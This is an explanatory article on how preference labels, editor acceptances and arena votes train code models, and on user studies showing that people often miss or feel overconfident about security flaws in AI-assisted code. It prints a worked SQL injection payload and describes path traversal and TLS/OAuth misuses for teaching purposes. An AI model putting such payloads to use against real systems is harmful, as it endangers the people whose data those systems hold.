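# Human judgement of security in the preference data used to train code models

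## How human judgements of code become training signals

A code model is a language model that writes or edits programs based on a request in plain language or the code a programmer has typed so far. Companies and research groups first train these models on large collections of existing code and text. They then adjust the models' answers to suit the people who will use them, partly using human reactions to code: which of two programs a rater prefers, whether a programmer accepts a suggestion in the editor, and which of two answers a visitor to a public comparison site votes for.

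Model builders can learn a good deal from such reactions about what people like in a program. Security is harder to learn this way, because a program can do everything its user asked for and still contain a vulnerability, and a person who does not notice the vulnerability cannot react to it.

A flaw of this sort, which lets an attacker do something the program's author did not intend, is called a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities belong to familiar types, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has listed since 2006 in a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The CWE has nearly 1,000 entries for software. Entry number 89 is SQL injection, which ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), one place higher than the year before. SQL injection is old and well documented, and a few lines of code can show it.

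### Two functions that add a student

Many programs use the language SQL to send commands to their databases. For one task in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants had to write a JavaScript function that takes a name and an age and adds them as a new entry to a SQL table named STUDENTS, which has columns for NAME and AGE. In the two short solutions below, `db` is an open connection to the database.

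```javascript
// Function A: joins strings
function addStudent(db, name, age) {
  db.exec("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");
}

// Function B: uses a prepared statement
function addStudent(db, name, age) {
  db.prepare("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)").run(name, age);
}
```

An ordinary test would add Maria, aged 20, and then check the table. Function A puts the name and age directly into the text of the command, `INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Maria', 20)`, and the database runs it. Function B sends the command with two question marks in place of the values and supplies the values separately. Both functions add one correct row, so both pass. They are functionally correct, which means that they do what the user asked on ordinary inputs.

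Now suppose that somebody types the following into the name field of a web form:

```
Ann', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --
```

Function A glues this in as well, and the database receives:

```sql
INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('Ann', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --', 20)
```

The apostrophe after "Ann" closes the quotation that the function opened. The number, the bracket and the semicolon complete the first command, and a second command then empties the table. The two hyphens turn the leftover characters into a comment, which the database ignores. Given the same input, Function B stores one student with the whole input as the name and does nothing else. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on web security, explains the reason in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. A prepared statement forces the programmer to define all the SQL first and pass in the values afterwards,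 so the database can always tell code from data.

MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for this flaw, notes that some database servers, including Oracle's, refuse to run several commands at once, so the attack above produces only an error there. Function A is still unsafe on such a server, because the name `Ann', 99) --` stays within a single command and overrides the age that the form supplied. Depending on the program around it, SQL injection can let an attacker read, change or delete private data, log in as somebody else, or run commands on the machine itself.

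### Why a security flaw differs from an ordinary bug

If function A swapped the name and the age, its first user would notice. Its actual flaw is harder to spot, because a programmer can add students for years and get a correct row nearly every time. The exceptions are names like O'Reilly, where the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the insertion fails. MITRE uses the same surname to show that stripping apostrophes from the input is a poor fix, since it may block an attack but stores the wrong name. This vulnerability therefore does cause visible errors in normal use, but a developer who runs into one may treat it as a minor problem with apostrophes and not look for a security flaw.

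Other flaws leave no such trace. In another task, Perry and colleagues asked for a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and the AI assistant often checked only that the path began with those characters. The resulting function works for every legitimate path, but it also accepts a path such as "/safedir/../secrets", which leads out of the directory.

Any harm comes late and often falls on someone who had no part in choosing the code. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers used the same injection string to compromise a large number of web servers, then altered the websites to serve malicious code. Visitors to those sites had neither written nor approved the faulty queries. A rater who prefers function A in a labelling session will not find out what later happens to the students' records.

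To see the flaw in function A in advance, a reader has to think of an input that nobody mentioned and know what an apostrophe does in SQL. Whether anyone can exploit the flaw depends on where the names come from. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, from the vulnerability itself, which somebody can exploit to do damage. The string joining in function A is a weakness that no outsider can reach if the names come from a fixed list inside the program, but anyone can reach it if they come from a web form. The eight lines of JavaScript do not show the source of the names, so even an expert may have to guess.

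People don't reliably notice the security flaws they miss. In a study by Perry and colleagues, participants given an AI assistant often wrote less secure answers than the control group, yet rated their own answers as more secure than the control group rated theirs.

### Labels, acceptances and votes

The most deliberate human signal is the pairwise label. A rater (a person who judges model outputs, for pay or as a user) gets one request and two answers to it, and marks the better answer. The request, answers and label together make a preference pair. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way, with an optional criterion for the choice, such as correctness or security. Without a criterion, raters use their own idea of what makes code good, and the label does not record their reasons. One rater might pick function A because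 it is a single familiar line, and another might pick function B out of habit, without thinking about attackers.

Careful labelling is slow. Liu and colleagues had 18 software developers, almost all with more than two years of programming experience, judge the pairs of programs in a benchmark. Each task took a developer 7.8 minutes on average, with correctness questions taking 6.8 minutes and efficiency or security questions about 9. The developers' notes suggest this is partly because they could check correctness by trying the code out, while efficiency and security are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. Three developers worked on each task, so one label took over 23 minutes of skilled work.

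Skilled people also disagree. For the part of the benchmark that measured general preference, the team took 309 programming tasks, had a language model write eight solutions to each, and chose the two solutions whose text differed most. Three developers then said which of the two they would use, or skipped the pair as a tie if they thought neither was better. This yielded 145 pairs without conflicting preferences. A company that collects hundreds of thousands of labels can hardly spend this much time on each, so its labels will presumably be noisier.

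Accepted suggestions cost almost nothing to collect by comparison, because programmers produce them in the course of their own work. The editor shows code that the model has predicted, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, says its Tab model runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor. The editor shows a prediction only when the model's confidence is high enough, and the user presses Tab to accept it. The company reported over 400 million requests a day, which gives it a very large record of what users accepted and rejected.

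The usual summary of such a record is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. The person judging is the developer who needs the code, which is an advantage over a hired rater with no stake in it. But the developer sees only one candidate and may decide at a glance. The record also omits the reason for each acceptance. If the editor offers the line in function A to someone who wants to add a student, the line fits and works, so pressing Tab to accept it is sensible.

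An arena is a site that collects judgements from the public. A visitor enters a request, receives answers from two models, usually unnamed, and votes for one. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, from which Liu and colleagues borrowed their instruction that raters should choose the response they would use and skip the pair if the two are tied. The site keeps the vote along with the request and both answers. Visitors choose their own requests and spend as long as they like. Nobody tests whether they can program or know what an injection attack is. On some sites they can run the code, which helps them judge whether it works but adds little about how well it would withstand an attack. Operators use the votes mainly to rank models, but a vote has the same form as a preference pair, so a developer who obtains the votes can train on them.

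### From a judgement to a changed model

A model's output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A human judgement influences the model only if it is used to change those numbers, and several procedures can do this.

One of them goes through a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and produces a single number, the score. Its builders train it on preference pairs, so that answers which raters preferred get higher scores than answers which raters turned down. To connect scores with choices they commonly use a formula that bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

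$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the request, and *A* and *B* are the two answers. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater shown *x* will choose *A* over *B*. On the right, *r*(*x*, *A*) and *r*(*x*, *B*) are the scores of the two answers, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is one half. If *A* scores 1 higher than *B*, it is about 73 per cent, and if *A* scores 3 higher, it is about 95 per cent.

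Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so a label from someone who never considered security counts as much as one from someone who did.

The reward model then replaces the raters. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the code model writes answers to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the code model's weights slightly. A positive signal makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of its earlier self. The loop often runs for thousands or millions of batches, so the reward model scores many programs that no human has read. Whatever it learned from the labels, including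 any tendency to score function A and function B the same, affects all of those scores.

Direct preference optimisation trains the code model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it computes the code model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers and compares them with those of a frozen starting copy. It then changes the weights to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but the score *r* is replaced by the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. If a rater preferred function A, training pushes the model towards joining strings in response to that request and away from using the prepared statement.

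Developers can train a model on users' reactions to single suggestions without paired comparisons or a scoring model. They assign the reward directly, giving a higher number when the user accepts a suggestion and a lower one when the user does not. Cursor trains its Tab model by reinforcement learning on acceptances and rejections, and releases new versions to users frequently throughout the day to collect the data. Frequent releases matter because the usual algorithms learn from samples that the current model has recently produced, as Lambert notes, so reactions to last month's model are of limited use.

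Human reactions are now one of several influences on how code models are trained. Unlike most of what language models write, a program can often be checked by running it against tests, and the model can be rewarded if the program passes. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) dates a shift in research towards reinforcement learning to 2025 onward, and has a section on such checkable rewards. Tests have practical limits. Liu and colleagues note that a fragment of code may not run on its own, and that a complete program may need particular hardware or software versions. Besides tests and people, they name a third source of preferences, which is other language models acting as judges.

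Test results don't depend on the raters' tastes and moods, but they do depend on the inputs someone chose. Function A and function B get the same reward from a test that adds Maria, aged 20. To tell them apart, whoever writes the test has to include a name like the one that emptied the table.

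## The Stanford experiment on security and confidence

The student-table task and the "/safedir" task both come from an experiment that Perry and colleagues ran at Stanford University. They released a first version of the paper in November 2022 and published the final version at a computer security conference a year later, after regrading some answers and redoing the statistics. Participants wrote code, most of them with access to an AI assistant, and decided when an answer was good enough to hand in, which is much like a programmer's decision to accept a suggestion. They did not compare two programs or label preference pairs.

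### Participants, tasks and grading

The team recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth, mostly students at two large American universities, and several professional programmers at four companies. Each received a $30 gift card. To show that they could program, participants had to work out that a short loop reverses the phrase "hello world". Some failed the check or quit, leaving 47. About two thirds of these were undergraduates, and 87 per cent were between 18 and 24.

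The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to a group with an assistant and 14 to a control group without one. They chose this two-to-one split because they also wanted plenty of material on how people use an assistant. The groups were fairly similar. About three in ten people in each had taken a computer security class, and the participant list in the appendix gives a median of four years' programming for the assisted group and six for the control group.

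The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continues the text or code it receives. Participants typed a prompt into a separate window and copied anything they wanted into their editor. Both groups could run their code and search the web, and they had two hours for six tasks. The researchers dropped one task, which was to display a user's text in a browser window, because its wording was too vague.

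Perry and colleagues told all participants at the start that the problems were "security-related". Programmers at work and visitors to an arena seldom get this hint, so the participants were probably more alert to security than most people who judge code. Even so, only 1 per cent of their prompts contained language about security or safety, according to the counts in the first version of the paper.

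Two authors read all the solutions, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. Two raters then graded every answer for correctness and security. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For security, kappa ranged from 0.68 on the signing task to 0.88 on the directory task, and for correctness it ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. When the raters disagreed, three authors met and decided by majority. These are good scores, but they come from specialists who already had a list of possible mistakes, and even they disagreed fairly often on the signing task.

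### Results on the five tasks

The table gives numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages. It leaves out answers that were partly secure and answers that the raters could not grade, usually because the code was missing or did not run.

| Task | Secure, with assistant (of 33) | Secure, without (of 14) | Insecure, with assistant (of 33) | Insecure, without (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
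| Encryption (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
| Signing a message (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
| Sandboxed directory (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| SQL (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) in the paper's table, 1 (7%) in its text |
| Number formatting (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) |

In the encryption task, participants had to write two functions, one to encrypt a text with a given key and one to decrypt it. Assisted participants were significantly more likely to use trivial methods such as a substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another and can be broken by hand. Code that uses such a cipher still passes a simple test, because decryption returns the original text.

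Participant 1010 made a subtler mistake. The assistant suggested a well-regarded modern cipher but left out the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering, and the participant concluded from this that the tag was unnecessary. According to the appendix, this person held a doctoral or professional degree, had programmed for 48 years and had taken a security class.

In the signing task, participants had to produce an ECDSA digital signature, which proves that the holder of a private key approved a message. ECDSA normally uses a fresh random number for each signature, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the private key. Most errors came from poor randomness in the library the assistant had picked. The documentation of such libraries often warns that they are insecure.

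The signing row has no insecure answers because the raters counted answers with poor randomness as partly secure. Partly secure answers were about equally common in both groups, at 61 per cent with the assistant and 64 per cent without. The groups differed more in answers that the raters could not grade, with 12 of 33 in the assisted group and 2 of 14 in the other. So the gap in secure answers, 3 per cent with the assistant and 21 per cent without, is partly due to assisted participants who never produced a working signature.

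For the directory task, a safe function has to block two ways out of "/safedir": a path containing "..", as in the earlier example, and a symbolic link, which is a file entry that points to another place on the disk. Participant 1004 got a function that opened files, then asked the assistant to make it refuse anything outside the directory. The assistant added a check on the first characters of the path, and the participant accepted it. The participant had thought of the restriction but could not tell that the code failed to enforce it. Participants who solved the task either already knew how to work out where a path actually leads or learned how on the web, which people with an assistant may have consulted less.

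The contrast between function A and function B comes from the SQL task. The assistant often wrote correct queries but built them by joining strings. Participant 1042's first prompt did not mention SQL and produced nothing useful. The second asked for a function to add the inputs to a table named "Students", and the participant copied the resulting string-joining code into the editor.

The C task, which asked for a number such as 7000000 to be written as the text "7,000,000", did not follow the pattern of the others. Participants spent about 31 minutes on it, against 11 to 14 on each of the other tasks, and many struggled to get the assistant to write C instead of JavaScript or Go. The assisted group had slightly better shares of secure and insecure answers, but its code more often allowed integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it. Perry and colleagues call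 the result inconclusive. A parallel user study of a C task also found little effect on security.

### Confidence and trust

After each task, participants rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). On all five tasks, the assisted group's average was higher than the control group's. The published paper by Perry and colleagues shows the ratings mainly as a chart, but the first version gives separate averages for participants whose answers were secure and those whose answers were not.

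| Task | Secure answer, with assistant | Insecure answer, with assistant | Secure answer, without | Insecure answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Directory | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| SQL | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

In the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure ones on every task, though sometimes only slightly. In the assisted group, people with insecure answers were the more confident on the encryption, directory and C tasks. Several of these averages come from only a few participants, and the 5.00 for signing comes from one person, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a company could not clean up its labels by keeping only those from raters who felt sure about security, since on three of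 these five tasks that filter would have favoured people with insecure answers.

The assisted group also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On all five tasks, participants with insecure answers reported more trust than those with secure answers. On the directory task, the averages were 4.0 and 1.5. This doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes, because participants gave their ratings after finishing, and someone who had just found a security flaw in a suggestion would naturally report less trust in the AI.

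Their comments suggest why they trusted the AI. One participant, who was weak in JavaScript, assumed that the AI knew more. Another was reassured to see library functions. Participant 1040 could not remember whether a key had to be prime and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

The assistant gave participant 1008 an insecure signing function that was also missing the import for its library, ecdsa. The participant used the error message to identify the library, fixed the problem, and wrote tests for correctness. The code passed, and the participant submitted it.

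A test of this kind signs a message and checks the signature, and a signature made with predictable numbers passes just as well as any other. The participant's careful testing could therefore only have raised their confidence in an insecure answer. Inexperience does not explain the case either, since Participant 1008, a non-student aged between 65 and 74, had programmed for 44 years, though without ever taking a security class.

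### What participants copied and what they changed

Perry and colleagues logged each time a participant copied the assistant's output into the editor, and used copying as a rough measure of acceptance. They split the figures by whether the participant had security experience.

| Share of AI outputs copied | Encryption | Signing | Directory | SQL | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 22.4% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25.3% | 0% |
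| Security experience | 9.2% | 16.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 0% |

On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied almost four times as large a share of the suggestions they saw as participants with it. On the signing task, experience made no visible difference. One possible reason is that participants could see the string joining in the suggested line, whereas the weakness of a signing library lies in code and documentation they never opened. This is a guess, because the assisted group included only ten people with security training.

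Measuring copying alone misses participants who retyped a suggestion or pasted it and then reworked it, so the researchers also measured edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn the closest AI output into a participant's final answer. By this measure, 87 per cent of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Insecure and partly secure answers varied widely in their distance from the assistant's output, and some were close to it.

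The distance between the secure answers and the assistant's output shows that few secure answers were straight copies. Some participants surely made the assistant's code safe by editing it, but others may have ignored the assistant and written the function from scratch, and the distance alone cannot distinguish the two.

Two authors also watched the screen recordings to trace where each mistake came from. Among the assisted participants, 30 per cent introduced an SQL injection flaw in a way that involved the assistant, and 6 per cent did so without it. For failing to handle symbolic links, the figures were 73 and 15 per cent. The first figure in each pair counts every mistake in which the assistant played a part, even if the participant and a web page also contributed, so it overstates how many mistakes came from the model alone.

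Participants who adjusted the assistant's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is, gave fewer insecure answers on several tasks (20 against 70 per cent on encryption). The researchers point out that people comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to write safer code and to change the settings.

### How firm the statistics are

According to the abstract of the published paper, assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code". *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an interview study on security practice, restates the finding in the same terms. However, Perry and colleagues wrote only "less secure code" in a 2023 workshop abstract, and this milder wording fits the data better.

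The word "significantly" is based on comparisons within single tasks. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The outcome tested differs between tasks. It is the share of insecure answers for encryption (p = 0.017) and SQL injection (p = 0.041), the share of secure answers for signing (p = 0.039), and the mishandling of symbolic links for the directory task (p = 0.019). Having several possible outcomes to choose from on every task makes it easier to find one with p below 0.05.

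Perry and colleagues give two different figures for SQL injection in the control group. Their text reports it in 7 per cent of control answers (1 person), compared with 36 per cent of assisted answers (12 people), but their results table gives 21 per cent for the control group (3 people). The table is probably right, because its control figures add up to all 14 participants and agree with the 64 per cent of correct control answers reported in the text. The 7 per cent matches the first version of the paper, which predates the regrading, so it looks like it was left over from that version.

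The correction changes the conclusion. A chi-squared test, the standard comparison of counts between groups, gives the published p of 0.041 if one control participant wrote an injectable query. If three did, p is about 0.3, which is no evidence of a difference.

Small numbers also weaken the signing result. The chi-squared test relies on an approximation that works badly with counts as small as one secure answer in one group and three in the other. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for signing. The evidence for encryption is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02.

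The researchers also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a secure answer while holding the others fixed. The factors included the assistant, security classes, student status and years of programming. Because there were five tasks, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which guards against results that look significant by luck. It ranks the five p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones, from 0.01 for the smallest up to 0.05 for the largest. The smallest p-value for the assistant was 0.018, on encryption, which misses its threshold of 0.01. The next smallest was 0.166, on signing, so the assistant's effect was not significant on any task after the correction.

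In the regression pooled over all five tasks, participants with access to the assistant had roughly half the odds of giving a secure answer (p = 0.056). This difference is about as large as the one between people who had never taken a security class and people who had. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the odds to slightly more than equal odds, so the data are compatible with a large harm and barely compatible with none.

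The regression also depends on how the authors classified partly secure answers. They counted these as secure for encryption and the directory, and as insecure for signing and C. There is some justification for this, since a partial failure is more serious on some tasks than on others, but such choices change the estimates. On the C task, the assistant's estimated effect was slightly negative in the first version and positive in the published one, although neither was significant.

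The paper reports average confidence ratings but no significance tests for them. The direction is the same on all five tasks, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the same 47 people supplied all five sets of ratings, so the results are not independent.

### Students, a 2022 model and the authors' advice on feedback

Most participants were students, and Perry and colleagues acknowledge that working developers may know more about security and have better reasons to test their code. In NYU's *Using AI-assisted code may not be risky business* (2022), Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a co-author of the parallel study in C, gave the same warning about that study's all-student sample. Participants 1008 and 1010 had long experience and still missed such flaws, but two people are too few to show how often professionals do.

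The model is the most dated part of the experiment. Codex completed text and often needed extra prompting to stay in one programming language, and current assistants are far more capable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that a 2023 replication of an earlier test found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54 to 27.25 per cent. The percentages of insecure answers from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what people produce with an assistant today.

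The experiment's results also combine how often the assistant offered flawed code with how often participants accepted it. The rate at which assistants offer flawed code changes with every new model. The acceptance rate matters more for preference data, but the experiment did not measure it separately, because it did not give every participant the same flawed program and record who objected. The closest evidence comes from individual cases in which participants read the flawed code, sometimes tested it, and submitted it.

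Perry and colleagues recommend safer default settings in cryptographic libraries, warnings inside the editor, and systems that rewrite a user's prompt to make flawed output less likely. For training, they suggest that developers use samples of expert code to re-weight the training data, and include feedback aimed at security when they tune a model on pairwise human feedback.

For the two functions that add a student, this would mean asking raters which one they prefer and which one better withstands an attack. The security label is useful only if raters can tell which function is more secure. In the Stanford experiment, deciding which answers were secure took two trained graders with a list of known mistakes, and a third author to break ties.

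## Later user studies with other assistants, tasks and participants

Later studies with other assistants, languages and participants support the Stanford experiment's finding of misplaced confidence far more strongly than its finding that code became less secure. Five of them compared code written with and without an ordinary assistant, and none found that the assistant made the code significantly less secure overall. Those that also measured confidence found that many participants wrongly thought their code was secure, including people who had worked without any AI.

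### Two studies of programming in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to finish a shopping-list program in C. The program stored the items as a linked list, in which each record holds the memory address of the next. The students had to write eleven functions, for example to add an item or save the list to a file. C leaves managing memory to the programmer, so a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Half the students saw suggestions in the editor from code-cushman-001, a fast OpenAI Codex model, and half worked without them.

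Three of the researchers spent about 22 hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. They counted flaws per line of code and called a flaw severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

According to the abstract, assisted students produced severe flaws at a rate "no greater than 10% more" than the control group. The 10 per cent is a tolerance the researchers chose, not a measured increase. They followed medical trials in which a new drug's side effects may be slightly worse than the old one's, up to an agreed margin. On average, the assisted students had fewer severe flaws per line, 22 per cent fewer in functions that passed the tests. The test of the 10 per cent margin gave p = 0.04 for functions that compiled and p = 0.06 for functions that also passed the tests, so the evidence for the abstract's claim is borderline.

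The advantage disappears if one counts severe flaws per function. Assisted students had 2.21 per compiling function and the control group had 2.09. The assisted students also finished more functions, so they handed in 451 severe flaws in total, compared with the control group's 290.

Students in the assisted group typed about 60 per cent of their code themselves, and that code contained 63 per cent of the flaws, so the students and the model introduced flaws at similar rates. But the students also accepted suggestions that contained flaws. Sandoval and his team traced one flaw, in which a program may keep using memory after releasing it. It appeared in the final files of 24 assisted students. For 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion, and 20 accepted at least one suggestion that contained it.

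One second-year student submitted a function identical to one the assistant had suggested. The function passed the basic tests, but it copied an item's name into a buffer of limited size without checking the name's length. This type of flaw ranked first on MITRE's list that year.

*Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), one researcher's retrospective on the experiment, distinguishes the code a model produces from the code a person ships after working with it. *Lost at C* measured the second. It cannot settle the Stanford claim about confidence because its exit questionnaire covered the students' backgrounds but not how secure they thought their code was.

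Owura Asare, Meiyappan Nagappan and N. Asokan (2024) studied GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, with 25 students and professional developers. The participants worked on two tasks, also in C: a user sign-in and a harder one, fulfilling a transaction. According to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), people with Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder task, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one. This is weak evidence that Copilot improves security, because the study had only 25 participants and found a difference on one task out of two, but it does not support the idea that Copilot harms security.

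### Professional developers and two Java security tasks

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured both security and confidence in a study of professional developers. The researchers recruited 44 developers with at least a year of Java experience through Freelancer, a marketplace for contract work. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without any AI tool. The researchers varied the order and which task used Copilot, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 without. All participants could search the web and knew that the researchers would assess security as well as function.

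The first task was to write a method that opens a connection to a server using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The second was to finish a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. The program had to use OAuth, a protocol that lets a program access a user's account with the user's consent and without receiving the password.

Every developer got the TLS connection working, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. For OAuth, 20 of 22 developers produced a working solution with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it (p = 0.007). The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

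Two reviewers then checked every working or nearly working solution against a list of known misuses, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.97). None of the solutions, with or without Copilot, passed all the checks.

On the TLS task, nobody verified the hostname, so their programs did not check that the server's certificate belonged to the server the program was supposed to reach. An attacker could therefore intercept the connection by presenting a certificate for a different server. Nineteen unassisted and 18 assisted developers chose an outdated version of TLS or did not specify a version. Two unassisted developers and one assisted developer wrote code that accepts any certificate.

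The OAuth programs lacked several protections that guidelines recommend. None included the state parameter, a random value that ties Google's reply to the session that made the request. None used PKCE, which confirms that the program collecting an authorisation is the one that requested it. Two unassisted developers also sent data over an unencrypted connection.

"Fully secure" is a strict standard here. A developer who left the TLS version unspecified failed a check because the default might be insecure, depending on the installation. The missing hostname check is harder to excuse. Because nobody produced a fully secure solution, the study cannot show that an assistant makes such solutions rarer. It does show that participants with Copilot produced more working programs with security flaws, twice as many on the OAuth task.

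After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The table gives numbers of people, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Condition | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Without Copilot | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| TLS | With Copilot | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| OAuth | Without Copilot | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| OAuth | With Copilot | 2 | 3 | 17 |

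Only the participants who disagreed that their code was secure had recognised that it was insecure. Copilot had no significant effect on the ratings. Across the two tasks, participants rated their code as secure when the reviewers' checks showed otherwise in 31 of 44 ratings without Copilot and 31 of 44 with it, so people who don't use AI also make this misjudgement.

Developers using Copilot explicitly disagreed that they had solved a task securely in 3 ratings, against 8 for unassisted developers. This is in the same direction as the Stanford result, but the numbers are small. There is also another possible explanation on the OAuth task, where 12 of the 22 unassisted developers had no fully working solution. Someone who has not solved a task may well disagree that they solved it securely.

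Mousavi and colleagues also read what the developers typed to Copilot. Seven of the 44 mentioned security, but five of them had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. Participant C9 got a working OAuth solution, asked for a security review and received advice about storing credentials safely, but stopped without acting on it. Participant D6 told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the first answer still contained all three TLS misuses. When D6 asked it to double-check the security, Copilot replaced the code that accepted any certificate.

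The researchers then added a request to the end of 38 saved sessions, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it based on security best practices. Copilot corrected the TLS version in 13 of 14 cases and added the hostname check in 42 per cent. It did not add the missing state parameter or PKCE. Copilot could have supplied some of the missing protection, but almost no participants had asked for it.

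### Passwords that people believed were safe

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) changed what participants heard about security before they began. Participants had to write the part of a Java application that registers new users and stores their passwords. A careful programmer stores a hash, a value computed from the password that is hard to reverse. Before hashing, the program adds a salt, a few random characters, so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

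The researchers ran the task with 21 computer science students in a laboratory in 2023 and with 80 freelance developers online in 2024. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no extra instruction, a request to use an AI tool, a request to store the password securely, or both requests. They scored password storage from 0 to 7, with 6 meeting the industry standard. If freelancers submitted unprotected passwords, the researchers reminded them to store passwords securely and let them resubmit.

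| Instruction (20 freelancers each) | Unprotected passwords at first | Mean score at first | Mean score after reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Asking freelancers for security made a large and significant difference, whether or not they were also asked to use AI. Asking them to use AI made no significant difference to the first submissions. Most of the freelancers who had left passwords unprotected could protect them when asked, so lack of skill explains only part of the failure. This matters for preference labels because a rater who chooses the better of two programs without a stated criterion has not been asked to consider security either.

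Some participants ignored a request to use an AI tool, and others used one unasked. Among the freelancers asked for both AI use and security, those who used AI scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.014). Yardim and her co-authors attribute the difference to the assistants, but the freelancers chose whether to use AI. Six of the seven who ignored the AI request also ignored the security request at first, or misunderstood it. They may have been less careful or less able to understand instructions, which could also explain their lower scores.

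One student in the laboratory asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and received an answer that also recommended BCrypt, a well-regarded hashing function. The student used the other suggestions but left out the hashing. In the interview afterwards, the student said that in a company they would have stored the password securely.

Another student, who had been asked for a secure solution, got good advice from ChatGPT at first but could not get the BCrypt library to load. The student then asked how to hash a password without extra libraries, and used the weaker, unsalted method that ChatGPT gave.

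On seven-point scales, the freelancers rated their understanding of security concepts at 5.7 on average and their knowledge of how to store passwords securely at 5.3, yet about half showed misconceptions. These ratings are of general knowledge, so they are not directly comparable with the Stanford ratings of particular answers.

The reactions to the reminder are better evidence of misplaced confidence. Of the 41 freelancers who received it, 35 revised their code and six declined. Several of the six thought they had already encrypted the password, but they had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Another believed the database had protected it. Four of the six had not used AI.

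### Gemini and a web application

Jost and colleagues compared 159 freelancers in three equal groups, one without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini and one with the paid version. The freelancers had to build part of a Python web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and gave each working solution up to five points, one for each type of flaw it avoided.

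| Measure | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean security score (of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Mean self-rated security (of 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
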